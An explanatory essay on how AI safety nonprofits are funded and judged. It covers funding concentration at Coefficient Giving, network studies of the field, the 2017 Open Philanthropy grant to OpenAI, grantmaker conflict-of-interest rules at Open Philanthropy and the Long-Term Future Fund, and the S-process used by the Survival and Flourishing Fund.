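# Insularity and Conflicts of Interest in Evaluating AI Safety Organizations

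## Who funds, reviews and criticizes AI safety organizations

AI safety organizations are nonprofits that aim to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence through research, training or policy work, outside the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. Redwood Research studies how to keep control of an AI system that may be working against its operators. METR measures what new models can do on their own, Epoch AI gathers data on the pace of AI progress, and the MATS program pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress until it ran out of money in 2025. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field back to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first wanted to speed up the development of human-level AI, but the institute shifted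 its focus to the dangers in 2005.

Most people who judge AI safety organizations fund them, work beside them, used to work for them or know them socially. A lot of money depends on whether their judgments are trustworthy. Coefficient Giving alone is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

Critics worry about both conflicts of interest and insularity, which are easily confused. A conflict of interest is a private tie or stake that could sway an official judgment, or could reasonably be seen to, whether or not it does. A field is insular when its members mostly fund, review, hire and debate one another, with little outside scrutiny. A county official who scores bids for a bridge while her brother works for one of the bidders has a conflict of interest, even though rival engineers, auditors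 and courts scrutinize her field. A grantmaker (a person who investigates applications and recommends or decides which get money) who has never met an applicant and has no stake in the outcome has no such conflict. But her field is insular if she, the applicant and the colleagues she consults all learned the subject from the same reading list. Withdrawing from the decision would resolve the official's conflict, but it would not make the grantmaker's field less insular, because her replacement would have read the same list.

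### Why the work is hard to judge

Donors pay for a safety nonprofit's research, and the nonprofit usually gives the results away. The public it hopes to protect neither buys nor chooses the research, so bad work doesn't lose it customers as a bad product would for a firm. No regulator licenses safety research either. Tax authorities may check whether a charity spends its money on charitable purposes, but not whether its experiments were any good.

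The deeper problem is that funders may never know whether their grants worked. As Campos and Schiff point out, an extinction event is unique and irreversible, so nobody can learn from repeated failures. If the catastrophe never comes, it is hard to tell which grants, if any, helped prevent it. Environmental groups can count species and measure carbon dioxide, but funders of AI safety have to rely on indirect indicators, and their choice of indicators depends on what they already believe about where AI is heading. One camp expects large language models to eventually automate safety research and welcomes AI companies' work on them. Another thinks that approach will fail and wants development to pause. The two camps may disagree even about whether a given piece of research did good or harm.

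Many funders and staff of AI safety organizations come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Its adherents consider counterfactual impact, meaning what a grant changed compared with what would have happened anyway. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research, a grant to an eleventh may achieve little, even if its papers are good. Campos and Schiff cite a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was called until November 2025. Critics say the grant helped the company speed up AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, slightly earlier or later, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over the company's attention to safety. The dispute continues because no one can observe what would have happened without the grant. Lightcone Infrastructure,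 the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, closed one of its own core programs because its staff seriously doubted whether the program had done more good than harm.

Because the field was young, funders relied even more on their judgment of people. When the first funders arrived, there were no degree programs in AI safety and few track records to inspect. Campos and Schiff note that funders had to back individuals and teams without the usual signals of credibility. Knowing the people seeking funding, or knowing someone who did, was a natural substitute.

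### Four kinds of judgment

Verdicts on AI safety organizations come from grant decisions, review of their research, public criticism, and later assessments of their track record.

Grant decisions matter most, since a refusal can close an organization. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post from Coefficient Giving's staff, describes three sources of the funder's grants. Some grants begin as outside proposals, some renew earlier grants, and the rest begin when staff identify a gap in the field, recruit a founder to fill it and help the new project start. This third kind makes up a growing share. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after first talking with him. When staff later consider renewing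 a project they designed, they are also judging their own idea.

The criteria for grants are loose. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, but warned that its staff weigh them "holistically". Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, published the funder's 2025 rejection letter. In it, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy thinking and doubted its political skill, but gave no scores. Formal scoring might not have served him better. He reports hearing from grantmakers that grantees could game explicit performance targets and that cost-effectiveness is very difficult to estimate correctly. But without scores, an applicant cannot tell whether a decision reflects careful evaluation or an impression. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient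 Giving* acknowledges that the technical team sometimes leaves an area alone because it lacks the expertise to tell good proposals from bad.

Much AI safety research never goes through a journal or conference, so review happens largely in comment threads. LessWrong hosts long technical posts and quick, detailed replies. The Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, accepts as members only people who have already earned significant trust from existing members, and its moderators do not consider a job in the field sufficient. Most debate about grants and organizations takes place on the EA Forum. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a reported article in Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, credits these sites with good-faith discussion at a speed that academic venues rarely match. It also says that when the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities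 why they did not publish in the usual places, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

Public criticism appears on the same sites, so critics, the people they criticize and their readers often know one another. Green-Lowe posted his criticism of the funders on the EA Forum a week after sending a draft to each of the five largest. Several corrected factual errors, and he thanked them.

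Track record is the least thoroughly assessed of the four. Coefficient Giving's recruiting post lists among the organization's advantages hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and "special funder access to private information about grantees and grantee impacts". This access is a real advantage, but it also means that the best-informed assessor of a past grant is usually the funder that made it, and outsiders have far less information with which to check the assessment. One commenter on the post asked for a public reflection on what went wrong with the OpenAI grant.

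### The funders in late 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest based on public information and best guesses, is the most complete overview of AI safety funders. The table gives its figures for the larger funders, counting only their AI safety work.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 |
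| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M | 2 |

Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. It grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that became known for ranking charities on measured results, which AI safety work cannot provide. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That roughly equals what all the other funders in the bulletin together gave in 2025.

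The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019, distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Temporary evaluators, often from within the field, spend a month or two investigating applicants and then recommend grants. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, so its funding totals consist largely of those donors' money.

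Until 2026 a newcomer with a small project could also turn to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pooled donations from the public and made grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to individuals. It began in 2017, when few others paid for such work. Its managers closed it because they had other projects they thought more valuable, and because many of their favorite grants, which went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics, created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. They chose not to give the name to a new team. The departing head argued that the fund's reputation reflected the judgment of particular people and that a new team should earn its own.

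Two successors divide the LTFF's work. The Transformative AI Fund, under Lowe Lundin, stays at the Centre for Effective Altruism and takes open applications from early-stage projects. The LTFF's old managers decide how to grant up to three-quarters of its remaining balance, chiefly through Lightcone Commons, a joint grant round of several donors that one of those managers, Oliver Habryka, started in 2026. The rest seeds the Transformative AI Fund, which the LTFF's departing head advises. Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. This removes a financial stake, but many of the same people still judge the grants.

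### How much of the money comes from one place

Coefficient Giving reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Its share of the field is less certain because nobody audits the field's total. Using the bulletin's estimates for all other funders, $351 million is about 70 percent of the 2025 total. The share is slightly higher using the bulletin's own figure of $400 million, a tally of grants listed publicly in two of Coefficient Giving's funds. For 2026, the bulletin's estimates imply a share of about 56 percent. The drop comes from new funders. Without the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, the share would be about 65 percent. All these calculations are rough, since some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another.

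Other estimates cover different sets of funding. An evaluator from the SFF's 2024 round estimated that Good Ventures, the donor, provided more than half of philanthropic funding, which excludes money from governments and companies. Transformer counted just over $205 million from Coefficient Giving since January 2024 toward "navigating transformative AI", about 40 percent of what the funder says it committed in 2024 and 2025. The difference is probably because Transformer counted grants under one heading instead of all commitments, and a share calculated from its figure would be much lower.

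Coefficient Giving has become slightly less dependent on its main donor, Good Ventures. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, over $200 million of which came from other donors. For AI alone, its staff still expected about $1 billion from Good Ventures in 2026. New wealth from AI companies may change the proportions again.

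When funding is this concentrated, one donor's preferences shape the whole field. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a few areas that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving. According to the SFF evaluator's list, these included many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on the possible sentience of digital minds, and the rationality community, including LessWrong. LessWrong, a main venue for criticism of AI safety funders, thus lost the largest of those funders. Coefficient Giving has since urged other donors to enter the field, partly to support organizations that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund. It estimated that it can typically offer new donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting donors, but its estimate also implies that good projects go underfunded when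 one funder passes them over.

### How close the field is

There have been two attempts to measure how close-knit the field is, one using co-authorship and one using careers. *What holds AI safety together?*, by two social science PhD students, maps the co-authorship network of 200 AI safety papers published from 2015 to 2025. The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works and following leads on X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar, then checked their selection against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

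In the institutional network, two institutions share a link if their people wrote a paper together. The link's weight is ln(1 + *ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each, so a ten-author paper split five and five gives a weight of about 3.3, and one split nine and one gives about 2.3. Chains of joint papers connect 95.6 percent of the institutions to one another in a single "giant component". The network's assortativity, which measures how much institutions link to others of their own kind (apparently universities, companies and nonprofits), is 0.087. It would be 1 if every link were within a kind and 0 if links were random. If 40 percent of links would be within a kind by chance, a value of 0.087 means about 45 percent are.

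The giant component is only weak evidence that the field is a closed circle. One joint paper is enough to link two institutions, and with about nine distinct authors for every paper in the corpus, long chains form easily. A field wide open to outsiders could produce one just as large. Measuring insularity would require counting ties to people outside the field, and a corpus built from the field's own canon leaves most of them out. The students also want a comparison field but don't have one yet.

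The assortativity figure is more informative. Universities, companies and nonprofits write together almost as readily as chance would predict, which is evidence against walls between sectors but is compatible with a single social circle that spans all three. The students did find two signs of narrowness. First, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions but ranked low on a measure that gives more weight to well-connected partners. Second, a few people who move between sectors hold the network together. Authors who appeared under more than one affiliation were under 10 percent of the total but over 60 percent of the top quarter by "betweenness", a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others.

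Commenters mostly criticized the sample. One noted that MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding the output of similar programs would bring the corpus to 400 or 500. Such programs borrow mentors from other institutions, and fellows may list their university as their affiliation, so universities could appear central because of how people sign papers. The students accepted the point and plan to test a larger corpus.

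In 2025, Green-Lowe reviewed the public profiles of AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and the SFF to count those with political expertise. He gave full weight to anyone with several years of paid work in politics that included persuading others to adopt a position, half weight to close calls, and 15 percent to people with about a year's worth of internships or side projects. One person qualified fully, five were close calls and ten had incidental experience, for a weighted total of five political experts. By a similar method he counted 19 academic-style researchers, nearly four for each political expert. He also found nobody on the AI safety teams who had made grants at a philanthropy outside EA, though he knew of one such person at Longview who worked on nuclear risk.

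He was hardly neutral, since all five funders had turned his organization down. He chose the weights himself, one person did all the coding, and he left out the SFF's anonymous evaluators. He infers that funders pay for about three times as much research as advocacy because they have researchers on staff, but the causation could run the other way, with funders that believe in research hiring researchers. Still, his finding that only one person in the set clearly had the background he was looking for does not depend on the weights.

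The census is also out of date. Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled within a year, and the funder has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. It is unclear how much the new hiring draws from outside the old circle. In 2026, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university and gave four colleagues as examples. A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

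## Rules for personal ties between grantmakers and grantees

A grantmaker who knows an applicant personally has two main options, disclosure and recusal. Disclosure means telling colleagues or the public about the tie while still taking part in the decision. Recusal means withdrawing from the decision, though some policies let a recused person keep supplying information. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) chose disclosure early on and defended the choice in an essay that people later cited when arguing for lenient rules at other funds.

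### The case for tolerating ties

Open Philanthropy published *Hits-based Giving* in 2016, when its author, Holden Karnofsky, ran the organization. The argument starts from expected value, the average of a gamble's possible results weighted by their probabilities. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000, so a funder who cares only about expected value will consider them equally good.

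Karnofsky suspected that riskier grants account for much of the good that philanthropy has done. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. Venture capitalists similarly make their money from a few great successes that pay for many failures. On this view, a funder should be willing to back projects that are more than 90 percent likely to fail.

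Karnofsky then applied the argument to friends. The best gambles look strange to most people, because otherwise somebody would already have funded them. The few people who see their promise tend to share the funder's values and ways of reasoning, and such people seek one another out. Open Philanthropy had also deliberately hired specialists with strong connections in their fields, so some of its program officers were friends with many of the people best suited to advise them or receive grants. Karnofsky himself lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and he said that requiring his friends to recuse themselves from advising him or seeking grants would have lost him some of the opinions he valued most. When a few projects do most of the good, a rule that blocks even one of them can prevent much of that good.

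Karnofsky conceded that personal ties greatly raise the risk of biased judgment, and that this would be a major problem for a funder looking for the best-evidenced projects. He listed five safeguards. Staff would always tell decision-makers about relevant connections, look hard for opposing views, try to understand the main issues themselves instead of relying on friends, ask how their relationships might be distorting their view, and get input from colleagues without such ties. Only the first and last bring in a colleague who could overrule the person with the tie, since the other three depend on that person's own effort.

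The essay overstates the drawbacks of recusal. Few conflict rules go as far as the one Karnofsky imagined, which bars friends from giving advice or applying for money at all. A grantmaker who is barred from voting on a friend's application can still write a memo on why the project is promising, and colleagues can weigh the memo knowing who wrote it.

Hits-based funders also get little feedback about their own bias. Suppose that one in ten of a fair grantmaker's projects succeeds greatly, but only one in twenty does for a grantmaker who favors friends. After 20 grants each, the fair grantmaker has a 12 percent chance of having no great successes (0.9^20), and the biased one has a 36 percent chance (0.95^20). Someone looking at 20 failures could not confidently tell which grantmaker had funded them. The problem is worse in AI safety because it is often unclear whether a project succeeded.

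Karnofsky also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision. He hoped that the best-informed staff member on each cause would eventually set its strategy and choose its grants, with less scrutiny from above as trust grew. That person is usually also the one with the most friends in the field. His reasons for giving them more power are the same as his reasons for tolerating their friendships, so anyone who doubts the case for more power has grounds to doubt the case for tolerating the friendships.

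### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million ($10 million a year for three years) to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. The grant was far larger than any Open Philanthropy had recommended to other groups working on AI risk. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit roughly once a week.

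Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organizations that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence events much more than a group that only studied the risks. The partnership would let Open Philanthropy encourage research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), press for analysis of future policy problems, and learn how the field worked. It was also comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had other large sources of income.

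OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership in response. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked with its leaders, and consulted other AI labs, safety organizations and their own technical advisors. The staff described OpenAI's leadership as highly "value-aligned" with them. They had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but they no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

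Under "Relationship disclosures" at the end of the page, Open Philanthropy reported that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy's view that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates rested "in large part" on the views of its technical advisors, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not explain whether those two had advised on this grant, whether anyone had discounted their opinions, or how it had handled Karnofsky's own ties. According to *Hits-based Giving*, every grant recommendation in 2016 needed the approval of both Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. If that rule still held in 2017, Karnofsky approved the grant when he was about to join OpenAI's board and marry into the family of one of its researchers.

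Open Philanthropy also counted personal ties among the grant's advantages, expecting informal relationships between the two staffs, both in San Francisco, to help the organizations communicate. This is consistent with the 2016 essay. The relationships gave Karnofsky access that a stranger would have struggled to get, but they also made it harder for him to judge whether that access was worth $30 million.

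The disclosure let outsiders make this criticism, and critics of the grant have quoted it in later debates. It was less useful for judging whether the grant was a good one. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman noted that the $30 million was about 3 percent of the money OpenAI was eventually expected to have, and concluded that OpenAI must be getting something besides money for the seat. He thought Open Philanthropy was lending its reputation, most obviously by endorsing OpenAI as a safety venture. If he is right, the personal ties mattered to people beyond Open Philanthropy's donors, since anyone who took the endorsement as an independent judgment needed to know who had given it.

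Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk. In the EA Forum thread *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, a commenter who appears to have inside knowledge wrote that Karnofsky had kept raising safety and governance concerns with OpenAI's leaders, and that the influence of a single board member is hard to establish. The commenter also rejected the idea that OpenAI had needed the grant and traded a board seat for it, describing the leaders' attitude as closer to a friendly invitation to join in.

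### From public to internal disclosure

Disclosures like the one on the OpenAI page had been part of a broader habit of openness. Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth account of each grant. It then stopped by default, mainly because the accounts took a lot of staff time. Open Philanthropy argued that near-complete openness suited it less well than GiveWell, which exists to advise the public. Open Philanthropy became legally independent of GiveWell on June 1, 2017 (Karnofsky 2017).

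In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures of personal ties to grantees and removed most of the old ones from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. The disclosure on the OpenAI page remained. Under the *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, grant investigators still had to tell the people who approve grants about any relevant relationship before approval. Open Philanthropy also revised *Hits-based Giving* to match the new practice.

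It explained that its views on what information is important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It may still disclose a relationship when it thinks others could learn from it.

Earlier that month, an outsider, riceissa (2017), had posted a list of 202 Open Philanthropy grants on GitHub, marking those with a relationship disclosure. Twenty-six, or about 13 percent, had one. Judging by how the list groups the grants, 11 were for AI, and six of those had a disclosure, compared with about 10 percent of grants in all other areas. Those six grants totaled about $36 million, most of it for OpenAI, according to a companion file.

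The count is crude because there are few AI grants and a disclosure could cover anything from an engagement to a much weaker tie. The staff who worked on AI may also have been more careful than others to report their relationships. Still, the gap is large, and it is what one would expect if the people working on AI risk in 2017 mostly knew each other. Since the change, nobody outside the organization can repeat the count for newer grants.

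Before August 2017, readers who found no disclosure on a grant page had some reason to think there was no important tie. Afterwards they could infer nothing from its absence, even for grants that had no conflict. A commenter in a 2020 debate about another fund's rules similarly complained that he trusted Open Philanthropy's work significantly less, because he now had to assume a significant chance that any given decision was unfairly biased. He also thought that its usual reasons for sharing less, such as the complexity of the issues and the risk of helping opponents, had little to do with conflicts of interest.

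That objection doesn't address privacy, which is a more serious reason not to disclose personal ties. A public disclosure names the grantee as well as the staff member, and the grantee may have agreed to take the money without agreeing to have a friendship or past romance posted online. But Open Philanthropy could have protected privacy by writing only that an investigator had a close personal tie to the recipient and that a colleague without one had reviewed the grant, without naming the relationship. Readers would then have known how often ties arose and how the organization dealt with them.

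### The conflict policy, step by step

Open Philanthropy later published a summary of its internal conflict policy. In the version on its website in 2025, it described a four-step process.

1. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants. It includes family, romantic partners, close friends, people who support them financially, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees. They update it at least once a year.
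2. The legal team reviews the list with the organization's leaders and, where appropriate, with the investigator. It then draws up a "material conflicts" list of the ties that require action.
3. For each of these ties the investigator must take a particular step. The mildest is to tell the other people who approve the grant. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate it. The strongest is for the investigator to withdraw from the investigation altogether.
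4. At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and about any step it requires.

Under the policy, staff also need prior approval for any outside payment, must disclose gifts worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse, and may not trade securities on a restricted list. Failing to report a possible conflict can count against an employee's performance, but reporting too much never does.

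This process is stricter than the approach in the 2016 essay. A lawyer outside the investigator's social circle reviews the ties before any particular grant is at stake, and recusal is one possible result. Its main weakness is that it tends to be least strict where the field is most insular. The legal team chooses between the three steps by considering the intensity of the conflict, the risk of bias or perceived unfairness, and "the availability of reasonable alternative reviewers". In a narrow technical area, the only other person able to judge the proposal may also be a friend of the applicant, or there may be no such person, so the milder step becomes the reasonable one.

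Disclosure is the mildest step, and the protection it gives depends on who the approvers are. At Coefficient Giving, the investigator now usually has to tell only one colleague, who is often busy, knows less about the project and has to keep working with the investigator.

Coefficient Giving kept most of these rules after it changed its name. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, as of June 2026, has the same private list, yearly update and three possible steps. But the summary no longer mentions a "material conflicts" list that obliges the investigator to act. Instead, the legal team "recommends mitigation measures". That sounds softer, although the measures can still include "requiring" an independent reviewer or a recusal, and the investigator must still tell the approvers about any required steps. Both documents only summarize internal rules, so the change in wording may not reflect a change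 in practice.

The 2026 version adds a section on nonprofit boards. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages its staff from serving on them, especially those of grantees or potential grantees, because a board member's duties of confidentiality and loyalty to the nonprofit can conflict with a grantmaker's duties. It suggests that staff attend as observers or share detailed feedback instead. It still allows board service under certain conditions, but the board seat at the center of the OpenAI grant would now go against its general advice.

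The list, the lawyers' recommendations and the steps taken are all private, so the public gets no more information than before. Coefficient Giving also does not publish how often it chooses each of the three options. Even a yearly total without names would show donors how common independent review is.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft

The LTFF faced the same problem with only part-time managers. They had handled conflicts informally, with a note in the spreadsheet where they voted. The other managers read the note and decided whether the conflicted manager should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could also veto a grant.

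In 2020 Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, asked the EA Forum for comments on a draft of written rules, the *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020). He expected a significant fraction of grants to go to people whom the managers already knew. The draft therefore required recusal in few cases and relied on openness to compensate. It was unusually specific:

- **Recusal:** a current romantic or sexual relationship with the applicant, one that ended less than a year ago, or a close family relationship.
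- **Public disclosure if the manager votes and the grant goes ahead:** sharing a home with the applicant, an older relationship of some substance (for instance, more than three dates), or a very close friend or partner who works for the applicant or gets money from them.
- **Disclosure without recusal:** a close friendship, roughly four hours a month together in a small group or alone, or a joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work.
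- **Neither:** ordinary friendship.

The draft also listed factors that managers should weigh for themselves, such as a past quarrel with the applicant, a debt of gratitude, or a project of their own that competed with the applicant's. It supplemented a general Centre for Effective Altruism policy, also still a draft, on employment, board seats and financial interests. Under that policy, a manager had to withdraw from decisions on grants to their own organization but could answer colleagues' questions about it.

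Several commenters found the draft too lax. One thought it obvious that a close friendship or an active collaboration should require recusal, and that any personal friendship should require disclosure. Another could not imagine judging a roommate, a close friend or a former partner objectively, and doubted that people in general could. A third said recusal seemed to have few drawbacks. The recused manager could still provide information, and the other managers could still vote for the grant. They would also have to investigate it more carefully, which Habryka said he wanted.

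Usually only one or two of the fund's managers knew enough to judge a given project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The group could spend at most about an hour on each grant, too little for the informed manager to pass on everything they knew. Habryka replied that after a recusal, the remaining managers would have to either reject a good project or take the recused manager's word for it. If they took the manager's word, the vote would look independent but would reflect their trust in a colleague. He thought this made the fund less accountable than an open vote by the person with the tie would. He also worried that frequent recusals would penalize applicants for getting to know grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know promising projects.

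He gave the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. By his account, Open Philanthropy staff had worked on projects that grew into the center, and some later took jobs there. Those staff knew the most about the grants, and he did not expect that Open Philanthropy had made them withdraw. When a grant manager had a conflict, he preferred to seek more outside references and give that manager's vote less weight.

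The strongest reply to him came from a commenter who compared the draft with the practice of the US Supreme Court, where a justice who withdraws from a case takes no part in the debate or the vote. The commenter argued that the policy achieves nothing if managers with large conflicts still end up making the decision. He wanted the other managers to research the application themselves, which would also reduce the advantage of applicants who were already "in the community".

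If the fund doesn't have time for a second qualified reader, Habryka is right that recusal either loses information or hides where it came from. With a second reader, most of his objection disappears. In 2020, the fund's small, volunteer-like team had an hour of group time per grant, but a funder as large as Coefficient Giving can't claim the same shortage for most of its grants. Whether a connected reviewer's extra knowledge outweighs their bias is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied in scientific grant review.

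Other commenters objected to the draft's provisions for public disclosure. They warned that publishing old relationships could embarrass grantees, put applicants off and press people into revealing things they later regretted. One proposed letting applicants ask a particular manager to withdraw, since the fund did not plan to publish recusals. Another described the rules for Australian public servants, who report any real or perceived conflict to a senior manager. That manager decides how to handle it and keeps a record that stays private unless someone raises a concern. Habryka was wary of boards and extra layers of decision-making in which nobody has time to think a case through. But he wanted the rules to be concrete, because more than half of the conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power came from romantic relationships that vague policies had failed to address.

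The sharpest criticism was of Habryka's use of Open Philanthropy as a precedent. He had cited its reluctance to use recusals, though he did not want to copy its secrecy. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy and the LTFF had different obligations to their donors. Open Philanthropy mainly advised a very small number of people who could ask for private details and had considerable influence over its work, while the LTFF's donors could judge the fund only by what it published. The commenter compared Open Philanthropy to a private company and the LTFF to one listed on the stock market, which has to report much more.

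The distinction is sound for donors, but applicants, rival organizations and the public also have an interest in how Coefficient Giving decides. Its choices affect them, even though they have no right to see its accounts.

The fund does not appear to have adopted the draft as written. EA Funds, the program that ran the LTFF, later used an internal policy, labeled a beta version, that reversed the default. A manager with a close friendship, a close working relationship, a shared home or a romance was to tell the fund's chair, without having to specify which it was, and then normally stay out of both the discussion and the vote. Colleagues could still ask them for information. If nobody else could evaluate the application well, the fund would consider passing it to another grantmaker. It would accept a conflicted evaluation only as a last resort, after the chair and the head of EA Funds had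 discussed it. These rules gave the commenters who wanted more recusal most of what they had asked for. However, managers no longer had to disclose conflicts or recusals in the fund's public reports, so donors who wanted more disclosure got less than Habryka had offered them.

### A housemate applies for $80,000

Suppose a researcher applies for $80,000 to spend a year on a technical project, and the grantmaker who knows the subject best lives in the same house. The table shows what each set of rules would require and what an outsider could find out if the grant were approved.

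| Rules | What the grantmaker must do | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, before August 2017 | Tell the decision-makers; may still recommend the grant | The grant and, normally, the tie |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | List the tie, tell the manager and approvers, and follow any step the legal team requires | Probably the amount and the subject, without the researcher's name or the tie |
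| LTFF draft, 2020 | Tell the other managers; may vote | The grant, and the tie if the grantmaker votes |
| LTFF internal rules, later | Tell the chair; normally stay out of the discussion and the vote | The grant, but the tie only if the fund volunteers it |

Coefficient Giving requires staff to disclose certain relationships on a private list. The policy does not name housemates, but they may well be close friends, which it does name, and staff must also list any other interest that might create a conflict. If a grantmaker lists a housemate who is a grantee, the legal team could only tell the approver, ask a second specialist to evaluate the proposal, or take the grantmaker off it. The team is more likely to choose the first option if the grantmaker is the only person on staff who understands the subject.

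An outsider would struggle to notice any of this. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the organization publishes almost all of its grants, with exceptions for safety, impact and privacy. But since 2023 its pages have mostly left out the names of individual recipients, and it has edited some older pages to remove them. If Coefficient Giving still follows that practice, a journalist who knew that the two people shared a house could not confirm from the grant page that one had received money from the other's employer. If the researcher had applied through a nonprofit, the page would normally name the nonprofit, but it still would not mention the tie.

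The LTFF draft gives outsiders the most information, but oddly, it requires a grantmaker's tie to a housemate to be published only if the grantmaker votes on the housemate's application, not if they withdraw. This may be a good incentive for recusal, but it means that readers see only the conflicts that the fund accepted. The housemate rule is also crude because it ignores the size of the home. Habryka had lived in houses of 18 or more people, where he saw less of many housemates than of casual acquaintances, and he suggested that the rule might apply only to homes of up to about seven.

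The LTFF did not publish rejections or the names of applicants. Habryka admitted that this left a significant number of decisions without accountability, and he didn't know what to do about it. A grantmaker could also favor a housemate by recommending that the fund reject the housemate's rival, who works on the same problem, and the rival would have no way to find out about the shared house. One commenter suggested that the fund send each rejected applicant a short explanation that included any conflicts of interest, and let the applicant decide whether to publish it.

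## Pooling the judgments of several evaluators: the S-process

A grantmaker's tie to one applicant matters less if she controls only part of the budget. In the S-process, several evaluators rank projects and each funder chooses how much weight to give each evaluator. The "S" stands for simulation, because the software shows participants how the grants would change if the funder trusted different people. SFF uses the S-process to distribute Jaan Tallinn's money, and in 2026 Lightcone Commons opened a version to other donors.

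### How rankings become grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its evaluators recommenders and recruits a new panel for each round, often with some repeat members. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve for that year, three of them anonymous. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the round's expected distributions at $34.92 million, all from Tallinn. According to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*, the panel recommended 89 organizations, and 86 percent of the money went to AI.

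For each application, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in the 2021 round, explains in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that recommenders entered the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. The list of applications also included an entry called "hold", which stood for returning money to the funder for later rounds. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, since he may think the first million dollars he entrusts to someone will be better spent than the third.

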